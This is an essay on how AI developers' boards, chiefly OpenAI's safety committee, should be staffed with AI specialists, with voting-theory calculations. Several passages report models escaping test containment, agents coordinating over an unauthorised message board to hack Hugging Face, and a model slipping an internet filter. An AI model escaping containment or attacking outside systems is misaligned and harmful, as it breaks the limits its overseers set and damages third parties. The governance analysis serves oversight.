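NIS2 may apply to some AI developers because they also run cloud services, search engines or social networks. The cybersecurity training it requires would help a board judge whether thieves could copy a model's weights, but not whether the model is dangerous.

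The most recent commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Developers should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them. The fourth layer is an independent board committee, which should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

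The accord is voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that outsiders find the models too complex to examine. Most outside directors would have the same difficulty, which is also a reason to care who sits on the committee.

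On 3 December the companies agreed that by the end of the month they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The companies also agreed that minimum internal standards for the controls would be due by 31 January 2027. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

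The standards cover the models, such as whether they reach into computer systems in unexpected ways, but not the people who oversee the models. The companies are also writing the standards, which risks the circular governance that Lowry and colleagues found in cybersecurity. The outside auditor reduces this risk if someone on the committee can follow the auditor's report.

Bank supervisors thought effective challenge needs incentives, competence and influence. The accord provides for incentives by asking for independent directors, and for some influence by telling the committee to see that problems get fixed, but it leaves out competence. Five lay directors could fill the committee, or a company could give the job to its audit committee. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic are not required to have any director who can read a safety report. The first three are listed on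 Nasdaq, so each already needs at least three directors who can read a balance sheet. Anthropic, which has issued a prospectus for its own share offering, will need them too if it lists in New York.

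## What does OpenAI's safety committee show about one specialist and two?

Since 2024, OpenAI has had a board committee much like the one in the accord, called the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). For most of that time the SSC had one AI researcher, and it gained a second in September 2026. It meets in private, but OpenAI announces appointments to it, and a trial and agreements with two states have revealed some of its powers and actions.

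### From advice to a veto

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024. It included four directors: Bret Taylor (the board's chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* reports that the company's chief scientist and head of security also joined. The committee therefore had plenty of technical knowledge, but those two worked for Altman, and all three were helping to check their own work.

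Two outside directors joined the board that summer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, had run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, and OpenAI (2024) called him "a leading expert in cybersecurity". Zico Kolter, who joined on 8 August, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models hard to trick or break. In 2023, his team showed that an automated search could find ways past the safeguards of large language models (OpenAI, 2024). A director with that experience is likely to ask who has tried to break a new model's safeguards and how hard they tried.

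In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Fortune (2024) reported that Kolter would chair it, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman was no longer on it. The committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns.

A year later OpenAI split its governance between two boards. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace the Group's directors at any time. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board but oversees safety and security at both organisations. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In October 2025 all the other directors sat on both boards.

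The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let the restructuring go ahead. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, has tracked what became of them. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

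A right to approve releases is stronger than a right to delay them, because management can't go ahead until the committee agrees. A committee that can only delay a release has to notice a problem and act in time. OpenAI (2025) described only the power to delay. The campaigners believe the committee now has both powers, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

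Management decides first, whichever right the committee uses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a new model, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI's committee therefore has much the same job as the one in the imagined release decision.

### Was Kolter ever a lone specialist?

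From September 2024 to September 2026, Kolter was the only member of OpenAI's safety committee who had worked professionally in AI research. If he had resigned, the others might have struggled to tell whether a test gave a model enough attempts.

But the lone-specialist design assumes that the other directors are lay people, and these colleagues had relevant experience of their own. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes their careers. D'Angelo was once chief technology officer of Facebook and now runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Nakasone would know far more than most machine-learning professors about whether thieves could steal a model's weights. Only Seligman, a lawyer, looks like a lay director, and even she dealt with the aftermath of the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures as Sony's general counsel.

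D'Angelo and Nakasone are probably technically literate, but their biographies don't prove it, and general experience of technology may not carry over to AI safety. Whether Nakasone counts as a specialist depends on the danger being considered. His field, cybersecurity, is closely related to AI safety when the danger is a stolen or escaped model, but much less so when it is a biological weapon. The committee most likely had one AI specialist, two technically literate members and one lay member, which is closer to a small mixed design than to one expert among laypeople.

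There is some evidence that this committee was effective. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had many other times asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back.

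Those requests changed what management did, which is the purpose of effective challenge. They are also evidence against any strong claim that a board with one AI specialist can't influence a developer. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the campaigners found no details of when or why it had used its powers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays lasted, or whether Kolter or another member first noticed the problem. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respected the committee, or that the delays barely affected their plans.

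Kolter also had advantages that many specialists lack. He chaired the committee, so management couldn't easily limit him to the last fifteen minutes of a meeting, and the committee had formal power over releases. A specialist with the same knowledge and an ordinary seat might have achieved less.

### An incident with no release to approve

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the campaigners, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

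There had been earlier signs. The agents had been using an unauthorised message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

A veto over releases would not have stopped the test, because nobody had asked to release these models. The agreements with the attorneys general let the committee oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models, but someone still has to tell the committee when a test goes wrong. It is not publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier failures. If nobody did, a second specialist on the committee would not have known about them either. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the incident.

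The campaigners also doubt that the committee has enough help. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to support their oversight. Two specialists could read more than one, but without staff they still couldn't go through 70,000 messages.

OpenAI announced two new directors on the day it disclosed the attack. David Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince runs the American bank BNY. They joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, sees the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, perhaps in 2027.

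They make sense for that purpose, and Vince, at least, comes from an industry whose supervisors expect effective challenge. But the Foundation's board grew from eight members to ten, so the share of AI specialists fell from one in eight to one in ten just as the company was dealing with an unusually technical failure.

In August the company stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the decision at length without mentioning the committee. The committee may have demanded the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

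### The second specialist

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked for the US government on evaluating advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but according to the OpenAI Foundation's more exact announcement, he is a non-voting observer on the Group's board, like Kolter.

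Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He writes that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

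The timing has two likely explanations. The announcement came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also agreed that by late October 2026 it would have a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board, and it had named nobody until it appointed Christiano. The agreement did not require that director to know anything about AI, so OpenAI could have appointed a third banker.

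OpenAI released Astra, a model that it thought might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, about a week before Christiano's appointment. The safety committee has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article. Kolter was still the committee's only AI specialist at the time of the release.

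OpenAI's structure page names only the committee's chair. Inside Philanthropy reported in June 2026 that D'Angelo and Nakasone were members, and Seligman was a member after the 2024 reorganisation. If nobody else has joined or left, the committee now has five members. The table shows all 11 Foundation directors after Christiano's appointment. The last column is a judgment based on their careers, since nobody has tested what they understand.

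| Director | Background | Safety committee | OpenAI Group board | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Machine-learning professor | Chair | Observer | Specialist |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Member | Observer | Specialist |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | Member in June 2026 | Votes | Literate, with expertise in security |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Member in June 2026 | Votes | Literate |
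| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer | Member in September 2024 | Votes | Lay |
| Bret Taylor | Head of the AI company Sierra | No known seat | Votes | Literate |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No known seat | Votes | Literate, but part of management |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Cancer doctor and former drug developer | No known seat | Votes | Unclear on AI, strong on biology |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Investor | No known seat | Votes | Lay |
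| David Vélez | Founder of Nubank | No known seat | Votes | Unclear |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | No known seat | Votes | Unclear |

By this count, the committee went from one specialist among four members to two among five, and the Foundation's board went from one among ten to two among eleven. Six of the eleven board members are probably technically literate, including the two specialists and Altman, who can't be an independent check on his own company.

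Neither specialist has a vote on the Group's board, which has nine voting directors. If the Group had to choose between a bigger sales force and a bigger safety team, Kolter and Christiano could attend the meeting but not vote. They do have votes on the Foundation's board, which can remove the Group's directors, but that would be a drastic response to a disagreement about a budget. The arrangement keeps the specialists separate from the business, but it also reduces their influence over it.

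Kolter mainly researches whether people can trick a model or get past its safeguards. Christiano has worked on whether a model will pursue aims its makers never intended, and on measuring what it can do, so he might well be quicker to notice that a test allowed only one attempt at each task. Neither is a biologist. Desmond-Hellmann could help judge whether the tasks resembled the hard parts of making a weapon, but she is not known to sit on the committee.

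Kolter and Christiano also seem to differ in emphasis. Kolter has said the committee is concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to human existence, whereas Christiano's statement is almost entirely about losing control of AI. Such differences can be useful if the other members can follow the argument, and D'Angelo and Nakasone probably could.

The appointment means that the committee would still have one AI specialist if it lost the other, and that either of them could have an ally who understands a technical objection. It doesn't show that the members now ask better questions, defer less to Kolter or reach different decisions, and outsiders can't check because the committee's minutes, votes and dissents are not public. Christiano wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but they can't yet judge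 the committee that way.

### Outside interests

When Kolter joined the board in 2024, he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up that specialises in AI safety and security, and chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. OpenAI disclosed both roles in its announcement. Advising a company like Gray Swan keeps a professor's knowledge current. It could also create a conflict of interest, for instance if OpenAI hired Gray Swan to test a model and the committee then had to decide whether the tests were good enough.

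Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI models. According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

This recusal protects the government's decisions from his tie to OpenAI, but it doesn't limit his work for the committee. He could still face awkward questions there, since he may have learned confidential information about rival companies' models that he could hardly use to advise OpenAI. The government can also no longer use one of its own experts to evaluate any company's models.

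The two specialists' known outside roles are at least different. Christiano could stay if Kolter had to leave while the committee discussed Gray Swan, and Kolter could stay if Christiano had to leave during discussion of a dispute with the government. In either case the committee would still have an AI specialist, which wasn't possible before September, when it had only one. It's hard to predict how often this might happen, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

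Directors with commercial ties raise a bigger concern. Not For Private Gain counted six such directors among the ten who served before Christiano. Taylor's company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company runs Poe, a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. Vélez's and Vince's banks are also customers. Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a fund that invests in AI data centres, and Altman has stakes in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

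Of the four directors in the table who are probably literate without being AI specialists, all but Nakasone are on the campaigners' list. These ties don't prove that anyone has voted badly. But people often learn about AI by running businesses that depend on it, and those businesses may benefit when OpenAI releases a better model. A director who learned this way has the competence for effective challenge but less incentive to use it.

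### A second pause and three dismissals

Less than two weeks after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI had another containment failure. On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the software that filtered its internet access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was the second pause in three months.

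The new specialist may not be the reason for this pause, which was broader than the one in August. The committee has no publicly known part in either decision, and a second escape within months gave management a strong reason of its own to stop. Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents by the time Christiano joined.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). About a week later, the three wrote to the safety committee and two other oversight bodies. Their paper, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argues that they had followed the working norms of the time. It says that Korbak and Balesni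 had dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their jobs, and that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access the company had failed to remove.

Their main complaint to the committee was that the way OpenAI had handled the dismissals, and the rumours that followed, may have made the colleagues who remained afraid to raise concerns or disagree openly. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out".

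Both sides could be right, because a company can dismiss people for breaking its rules and still frighten those who stay. But the three had just lost their jobs and were describing the mood of an office they had left. Before the dismissals, staff seem to have been willing to speak up. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing the development of AI, and Balesni had discussed cross-company safety work with board members. In November OpenAI began letting outside assessors work at the company, including METR, which the three feared it might drop.

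If the fear is real, it weakens the committee no matter how many specialists it has. Kolter and Christiano know what to ask about a test, but only the people who ran it can tell them what went wrong. Even the anonymous staff warnings that directors must receive each quarter under California law could arrive too late, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so only about two months after their first messages.

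## How many literate and specialist directors are enough?

Outsiders can't observe whether two AI specialists are enough for OpenAI's safety committee, but they can calculate what another specialist would add under stated assumptions. These examples use a committee of five, like the one in the imagined release decision. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured how often directors judge a safety report correctly, so the differences between committees matter more than the percentages.

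### Will a specialist be available?

Suppose each specialist is present, free to act and properly informed for 80% of decisions, and unavailable for the rest because of illness, recusals or late papers. Suppose also that one specialist's unavailability doesn't change the chance of another's. A board with one specialist then has a specialist available for 80% of decisions. With two specialists, at least one is available for 96% of decisions (1 − 0.2²), and with three, for 99.2% (1 − 0.2³).

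An objection also needs a seconder. If only another specialist can second it, a committee with one specialist never has a seconder, and a committee with two has one only when both are available, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of decisions. A committee with three has a seconder for 89.6% of decisions, because all three specialists are available 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time and exactly two are available 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time.

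Three specialists look much better than two on those figures, but the figures leave out literate directors, who can also second a technical objection. Suppose a committee has two specialists and three literate members, each available 80% of the time. Both specialists are available for 64% of decisions. Exactly one is available for another 32%, and in 99.2% of those cases at least one literate member is available too. A specialist therefore has someone to second an objection in 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.992 = 95.7% of decisions.

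| Specialists on a committee of five | At least one specialist available | At least two specialists available | A specialist available, plus a specialist or literate colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.6% | 98.8% |

Adding a third specialist raises the chance that an objection will get a competent seconder by about 26 percentage points if the other directors are lay people, but by only 3 points if they are technically literate.

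Absences may also have a common cause. Suppose all the specialists own shares in the same rival and must step aside for the same 10% of decisions, while unrelated absences bring the total each one misses to 20%. At least one of two specialists is available for 88.9% of decisions, and at least one of three for 89.9%. Adding more specialists with the same conflict of interest could never raise this above 90%.

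### Condorcet's jury theorem

An available director can still be wrong. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how often a majority vote gives the right answer. His result assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly. If *p* is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and a big enough group is almost certain to be, but if *p* is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

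Suppose a literate director is right 75% of the time about whether to accept a safety report. Five of them reach the right decision by majority if five, four or three are right:

0.75⁵ + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² = 89.6%

If a specialist is right 90% of the time and everyone else follows, the committee is right 90% of the time. With these inputs, five literate directors who think for themselves are almost exactly as good as one specialist with four followers. Nine literate directors would be right 95.1% of the time.

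### How much should a specialist's opinion count?

A mixed committee has to decide how far to trust its better-informed members. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) looked for the best decision rule for a group whose members share a goal but differ in ability. One of their examples was a company run by its heads of production, marketing and personnel. Shapley and Grofman (1984) presented the same rule in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* and also credited a 1979 proof by Shapley.

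The rule follows from the odds. Suppose that before anyone speaks, the safety report is as likely to be sound as flawed. A specialist who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to approve a sound report as a flawed one (0.9 ÷ 0.1), so the specialist's approval multiplies the odds that the report is sound by nine, and an objection divides them by nine. For a literate director, who is right 75% of the time, the factor is three (0.75 ÷ 0.25). If the directors err independently, the committee can combine their opinions by multiplying or dividing the odds by each director's factor. Taking logarithms turns this into addition and subtraction, so each opinion gets a weight of log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the director is right, and the committee should choose the side with the greater total weight. Since log 9 is twice log 3, a specialist's opinion should count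 twice as much as a literate director's.

Real directors have one vote each, so the weights are better understood as a guide to how much each director's opinion should influence the others before they vote.

With one specialist and four literate directors, the total weight is six and ties are possible. If the specialist is right, the committee is right whenever at least two literate members are. If only one is, the sides tie at three each, and a coin toss gives the right answer half the time. That comes to 0.949 + ½ × 0.047 = 0.973. If the specialist is wrong, all four literate members must be right, or three of them and the coin, which gives 0.316 + ½ × 0.422 = 0.527. Overall:

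0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.527 = 92.8%

Two specialists and three literate directors have a total weight of seven, so there are no ties. Both specialists are right 81% of the time, and the committee is then right too, because together they outweigh the other three. The specialists disagree 18% of the time, and the literate directors then decide by majority, which is right 84.4% of the time. Both specialists are wrong the remaining 1% of the time, which makes the committee wrong too.

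0.81 + 0.18 × 0.844 = 96.2%

The literate directors here mainly decide between two specialists who disagree, and they can do this even if their own judgment is fairly weak. Shapley and Grofman give an example with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right only 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one of the stronger members, because the weaker members can outvote the stronger ones. The weighted rule is right 92.7% of the time.

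### When a specialist is misled

The weights are based on a specialist being right 90% of the time. Suppose a new kind of model, or a very persuasive head of safety, leaves one specialist right only 50% of the time, but the other directors don't realise and keep giving that specialist's opinion double weight.

With one specialist and four literate directors, the two results above now have equal weight, so accuracy is 0.5 × 0.973 + 0.5 × 0.527 = 75%. With two specialists, both are right 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time and they disagree 50% of the time, so accuracy is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.844 = 87.2%.

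| Committee of five | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with one specialist misled |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows one specialist | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Five literate | 89.6% | 89.6% (no specialist to mislead) |
| One specialist, four literate | 92.8% | 75.0% |
| Two specialists, three literate | 96.2% | 87.2% |

The five literate directors do best in this test, but the comparison overstates their advantage, because management could mislead one of them instead. If one literate director did no better than chance, the group's accuracy would fall to 84.4%.

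Giving every opinion equal weight protects a committee against a misled specialist with little loss of accuracy in normal times. In normal times, the committee with one specialist stays at 92.8%, and the committee with two falls from 96.2% to 95.3%. When one specialist is misled, equal weighting raises their accuracy to 84.4% and 88.6%, respectively. A board that isn't sure how good its specialists are should therefore be slow to give them extra weight, at least if its other directors are literate.

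Deference to the specialist makes the committee less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a standard model in which each member copies an opinion leader's judgment with some probability. Suppose each of four literate directors copies the specialist half the time and thinks independently otherwise. The committee's usual accuracy then falls from 92.8% to 90.5%, which removes most of the benefit of having literate colleagues. If the specialist is misled, accuracy falls from 75% to 54%.

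### How good does literacy have to be?

The 75% figure is the least certain input, and the all-literate committee's accuracy depends entirely on it. If literate directors are each right 60% of the time, a majority of five will be right 68.3% of the time. If they are each right 85% of the time, the majority will be right 97.3% of the time, more often than on a committee of two specialists and three colleagues who are each right 75% of the time.

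Literate directors also can't improve on a lone specialist if their own judgment is too unreliable. Four of them can outweigh one specialist only if their combined odds of being right exceed nine to one. Each therefore needs odds better than the fourth root of nine, about 1.73 to one, which means being right at least 63% of the time. Below that level, the board does best by always following the specialist. A company that considers its directors literate after a two-day course may have reproduced the lone-specialist design without noticing.

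### When everyone reads the same papers

*The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, a later paper by Nitzan and Paroush, lists the conditions for the weighted rule: the members' abilities are known, they want the same thing, they vote independently, and the two options are symmetric. A board is unlikely to meet any of these fully, and independence is probably the hardest to meet.

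Directors who read the same report can make the same mistake even if they never discuss it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors makes it more likely that the majority will interpret the hair as an ideal observer would, but the ideal observer would be wrong too. A jury of any size can't be more accurate than the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

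Let *e* be that chance, and let *m* be the chance that the committee reads the evidence as an ideal observer would. The committee is right if it reads good evidence correctly or misreads bad evidence, so its accuracy is *em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *m*). Suppose management's papers would mislead even an ideal reader one time in ten. For two specialists and three literate directors, accuracy falls from 96.2% to 0.9 × 0.962 + 0.1 × 0.038 = 87.0%. Replacing a literate director with a third specialist would raise it only to 87.8%, whereas halving the rate of misleading papers would raise it to 91.6%.

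The line about single attempts would not count as misleading evidence in this sense, because an ideal reader would have found it in the appendix. The formula applies when the crucial fact is missing from the papers, as when Prosser withheld the latest financial projections from the special committee in the Emerging Communications case. A second source may then help where a better reader can't. The outside assessors now working at OpenAI evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If their findings reach the safety committee unedited, they could improve its accuracy more than another member would.

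Shared training can cause the same problem as shared papers. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, measured by the variance in its share of correct votes. If the correlation between any two members' votes is *γ*, then *n* members are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, five directors are worth 2.3 independent voters, nine are worth 2.6, and a board of any size is worth at most 3.3.

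Nobody has measured this correlation for directors, but researchers have measured it for AI models that judge written answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the test items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The correlation may well be lower for directors, who probably differ from one another in more ways than these models do. Specialists who trained at the same laboratory are the most likely exception.

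Agreement is also less reassuring when advisers' errors are correlated. In a simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), 14 advisers were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between the variables that determined whether each adviser was right, all 14 were wrong on about one in 2,000.

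In the extreme case, two specialists always agree because they learned the same methods. On a committee with three literate directors, they hold four-sevenths of the weight, so they decide every vote and accuracy is 90%, compared with 92.8% for one specialist and four literate directors. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating correlated members as a single bloc. Giving the pair the weight of one specialist raises accuracy to 92.8%, but the second specialist still adds no accuracy.

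### A question can do more than a vote

Voting models leave out discussion, which is much of what a committee does. If the specialist finds the line about single attempts and four literate directors don't, the specialist loses four to two, even with double weight. In a real meeting, the specialist would point to the line and some of the others would change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as the sharing of sources, which makes members' opinions more alike but bases each one on more information.

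So when a flaw is hidden, the chance that at least one director spots it may matter more than the majority's accuracy. Suppose a specialist spots it 60% of the time and a literate director 15% of the time, independently. Five literate directors all miss it 0.85⁵ = 44% of the time, so the committee finds it 56% of the time. Replacing one of them with a specialist raises that to 79%, replacing two raises it to 90%, and replacing three raises it to 95%. The all-literate committee nearly matched a specialist with followers in the voting model, but here it does much worse than any mixed committee.

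These figures are also invented, but the pattern probably holds wherever a flaw is much harder to find than to understand once someone has pointed it out. The literate directors' main job is then to recognise when the specialist has found something important.

The voting model also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Shapley and Grofman note that a group should require a special majority if it has a reason to prefer one option from the start. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one. The committee should then release a model only if the odds that the report is sound are better than nine to one. Each unit of weight by which approval leads triples those odds, so approval has to lead by more than two units. With two specialists and three literate directors, approval needs at least five of the seven units. One specialist and one literate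 director voting together hold three units, enough to stop the release.

### Two advisers who lean the same way

The discussion so far has assumed that directors' mistakes are honest. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, instead consider two experts who know the answer but each want the decision to go further in some direction than the decision maker does. The decision maker hears them one after the other. Consulting the second expert is never worthwhile if both lean the same way, but always worthwhile if they lean in opposite directions. In the latter case, a longer debate that allows rebuttal can bring out everything they know.

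Two former heads of AI product teams might both be inclined to release a model. If one exaggerates how thorough the tests were, the other has little reason to correct it. A researcher who usually thinks companies release models too early would have reason to correct them, and they would have reason to correct the researcher. The theoretical model concerns strategic advisers rather than colleagues who share a duty to the company, so "never worthwhile" is too strong for a board. A second specialist with the same leaning could still catch an honest mistake or attend when the first is ill.

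### A range for the committee and the board

For a safety committee of five, these models support two or three specialists, with literate directors in all the other seats. The choice between two and three depends on what is most likely to go wrong. Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Two specialists, three literate | Three specialists, two literate |
|---|---|---|
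| Original inputs | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| Literate directors right only 60% of the time, with weights adjusted | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| One specialist right only half the time | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Specialists always agree | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Papers mislead even an ideal reader one time in ten | 87.0% | 87.8% |

A third specialist adds 4 or 5 points if the literate directors are weak or one specialist is unreliable, but a point or less if the other directors are good or everyone makes the same mistakes. Two specialists from different backgrounds are therefore a reasonable minimum, and a company that doubts its other directors' literacy has good reason to want three.

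In the model, adding specialists beyond three still improves accuracy, and five independent specialists would be right 99.1% of the time. The reasons to stop at three are outside the model, and include the scarcity of candidates and the evidence from banks whose boards were full of experts.

On a full board of nine, the answer depends mostly on how the lay directors vote. If they follow whichever side has the stronger argument, two specialists and three literate directors are enough to match the committee's 96.2%, and two more literate directors raise it only to 97.3%. If the lay directors back management instead, stopping a release takes five votes from the directors who can judge the evidence. With only five such directors, all must recognise the flaw without help, and the chance of that is 0.9² × 0.75³ = 34%. With seven, any five are enough, and the chance rises to 84%. With nine, it is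 97%.

A sensible range for the full board is therefore five to seven literate directors out of nine, including the two or three specialists. Five could be enough if the safety committee can block a release by itself. Seven is safer if the full board can overrule the committee, especially if a founder has chosen many of the directors.

Judging by its directors' careers, OpenAI comes close to the lower end of both ranges, though its full board falls further short if Altman doesn't count. The shortage on the full board is less serious because the committee has the final say over releases.

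## What can a board do if it finds only one or two specialists?

A committee with two specialists and three literate directors is a sensible aim, but a company may not find two specialists. The Conference Board, a business research group, reports that only 2.7% of the directors of S&P 500 companies had disclosed expertise in AI by the end of 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. Tufford and colleagues found a similar share, 2%, in their larger sample.

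Disclosed general technology expertise rose much faster, from 20% to 51%. But a retired telecoms executive and a working specialist in AI governance both count as having technology experience (Business Chief, 2026).

Boards also have few openings. S&P 500 companies appointed 364 new independent directors in 2026, the fewest since 2016, or 7% of all independent directors (Morrison, 2026, *S&P 500 Board Composition*). At that rate, a nine-member board would have a vacancy about every 19 months, so a company with one specialist would need more than three years to add two more. It could add them sooner by creating new seats, as OpenAI did.

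### Why AI developers have fewer candidates

An AI developer can't recruit freely even among qualified people. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) reports that companies that disclose AI expertise on their boards come mostly from a few industries, particularly information technology. Many of those companies probably compete with AI developers, supply them or buy from them, so their directors would often have to recuse themselves.

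A board can rarely recruit researchers who work for a rival. American antitrust law generally stops anyone from being a director or senior officer of two competing companies, and few employers would let a more junior researcher help oversee a competitor. Someone who resigned to take the seat would swap a full-time salary, often with valuable shares, for a director's fee. University researchers and people at safety nonprofits would give up less, but developers and governments want to hire them too.

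Six companies signed the White House accord. If each wanted two or three specialists with no ties to the other five, they would need 12 to 18 people in total. That many suitable people surely exist, but some won't want the job, and a company that starts late may have to manage with one.

### Teaching the other directors

Training the other directors is the obvious way to reduce deference, because those who can follow the specialist's argument have less need to take it on trust. In a survey of 130 executives for The Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice*, 26% said their companies would focus on teaching their boards about AI, and 21% said their companies planned to add directors with expertise in AI or technology.

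Companies may underestimate how much teaching their boards need. Only 25% of those executives thought their board had little or no fluency in AI, while 66% of directors in a McKinsey survey cited by Axios said their boards had limited or no knowledge of it. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but directors are better placed than executives to know what they themselves don't understand.

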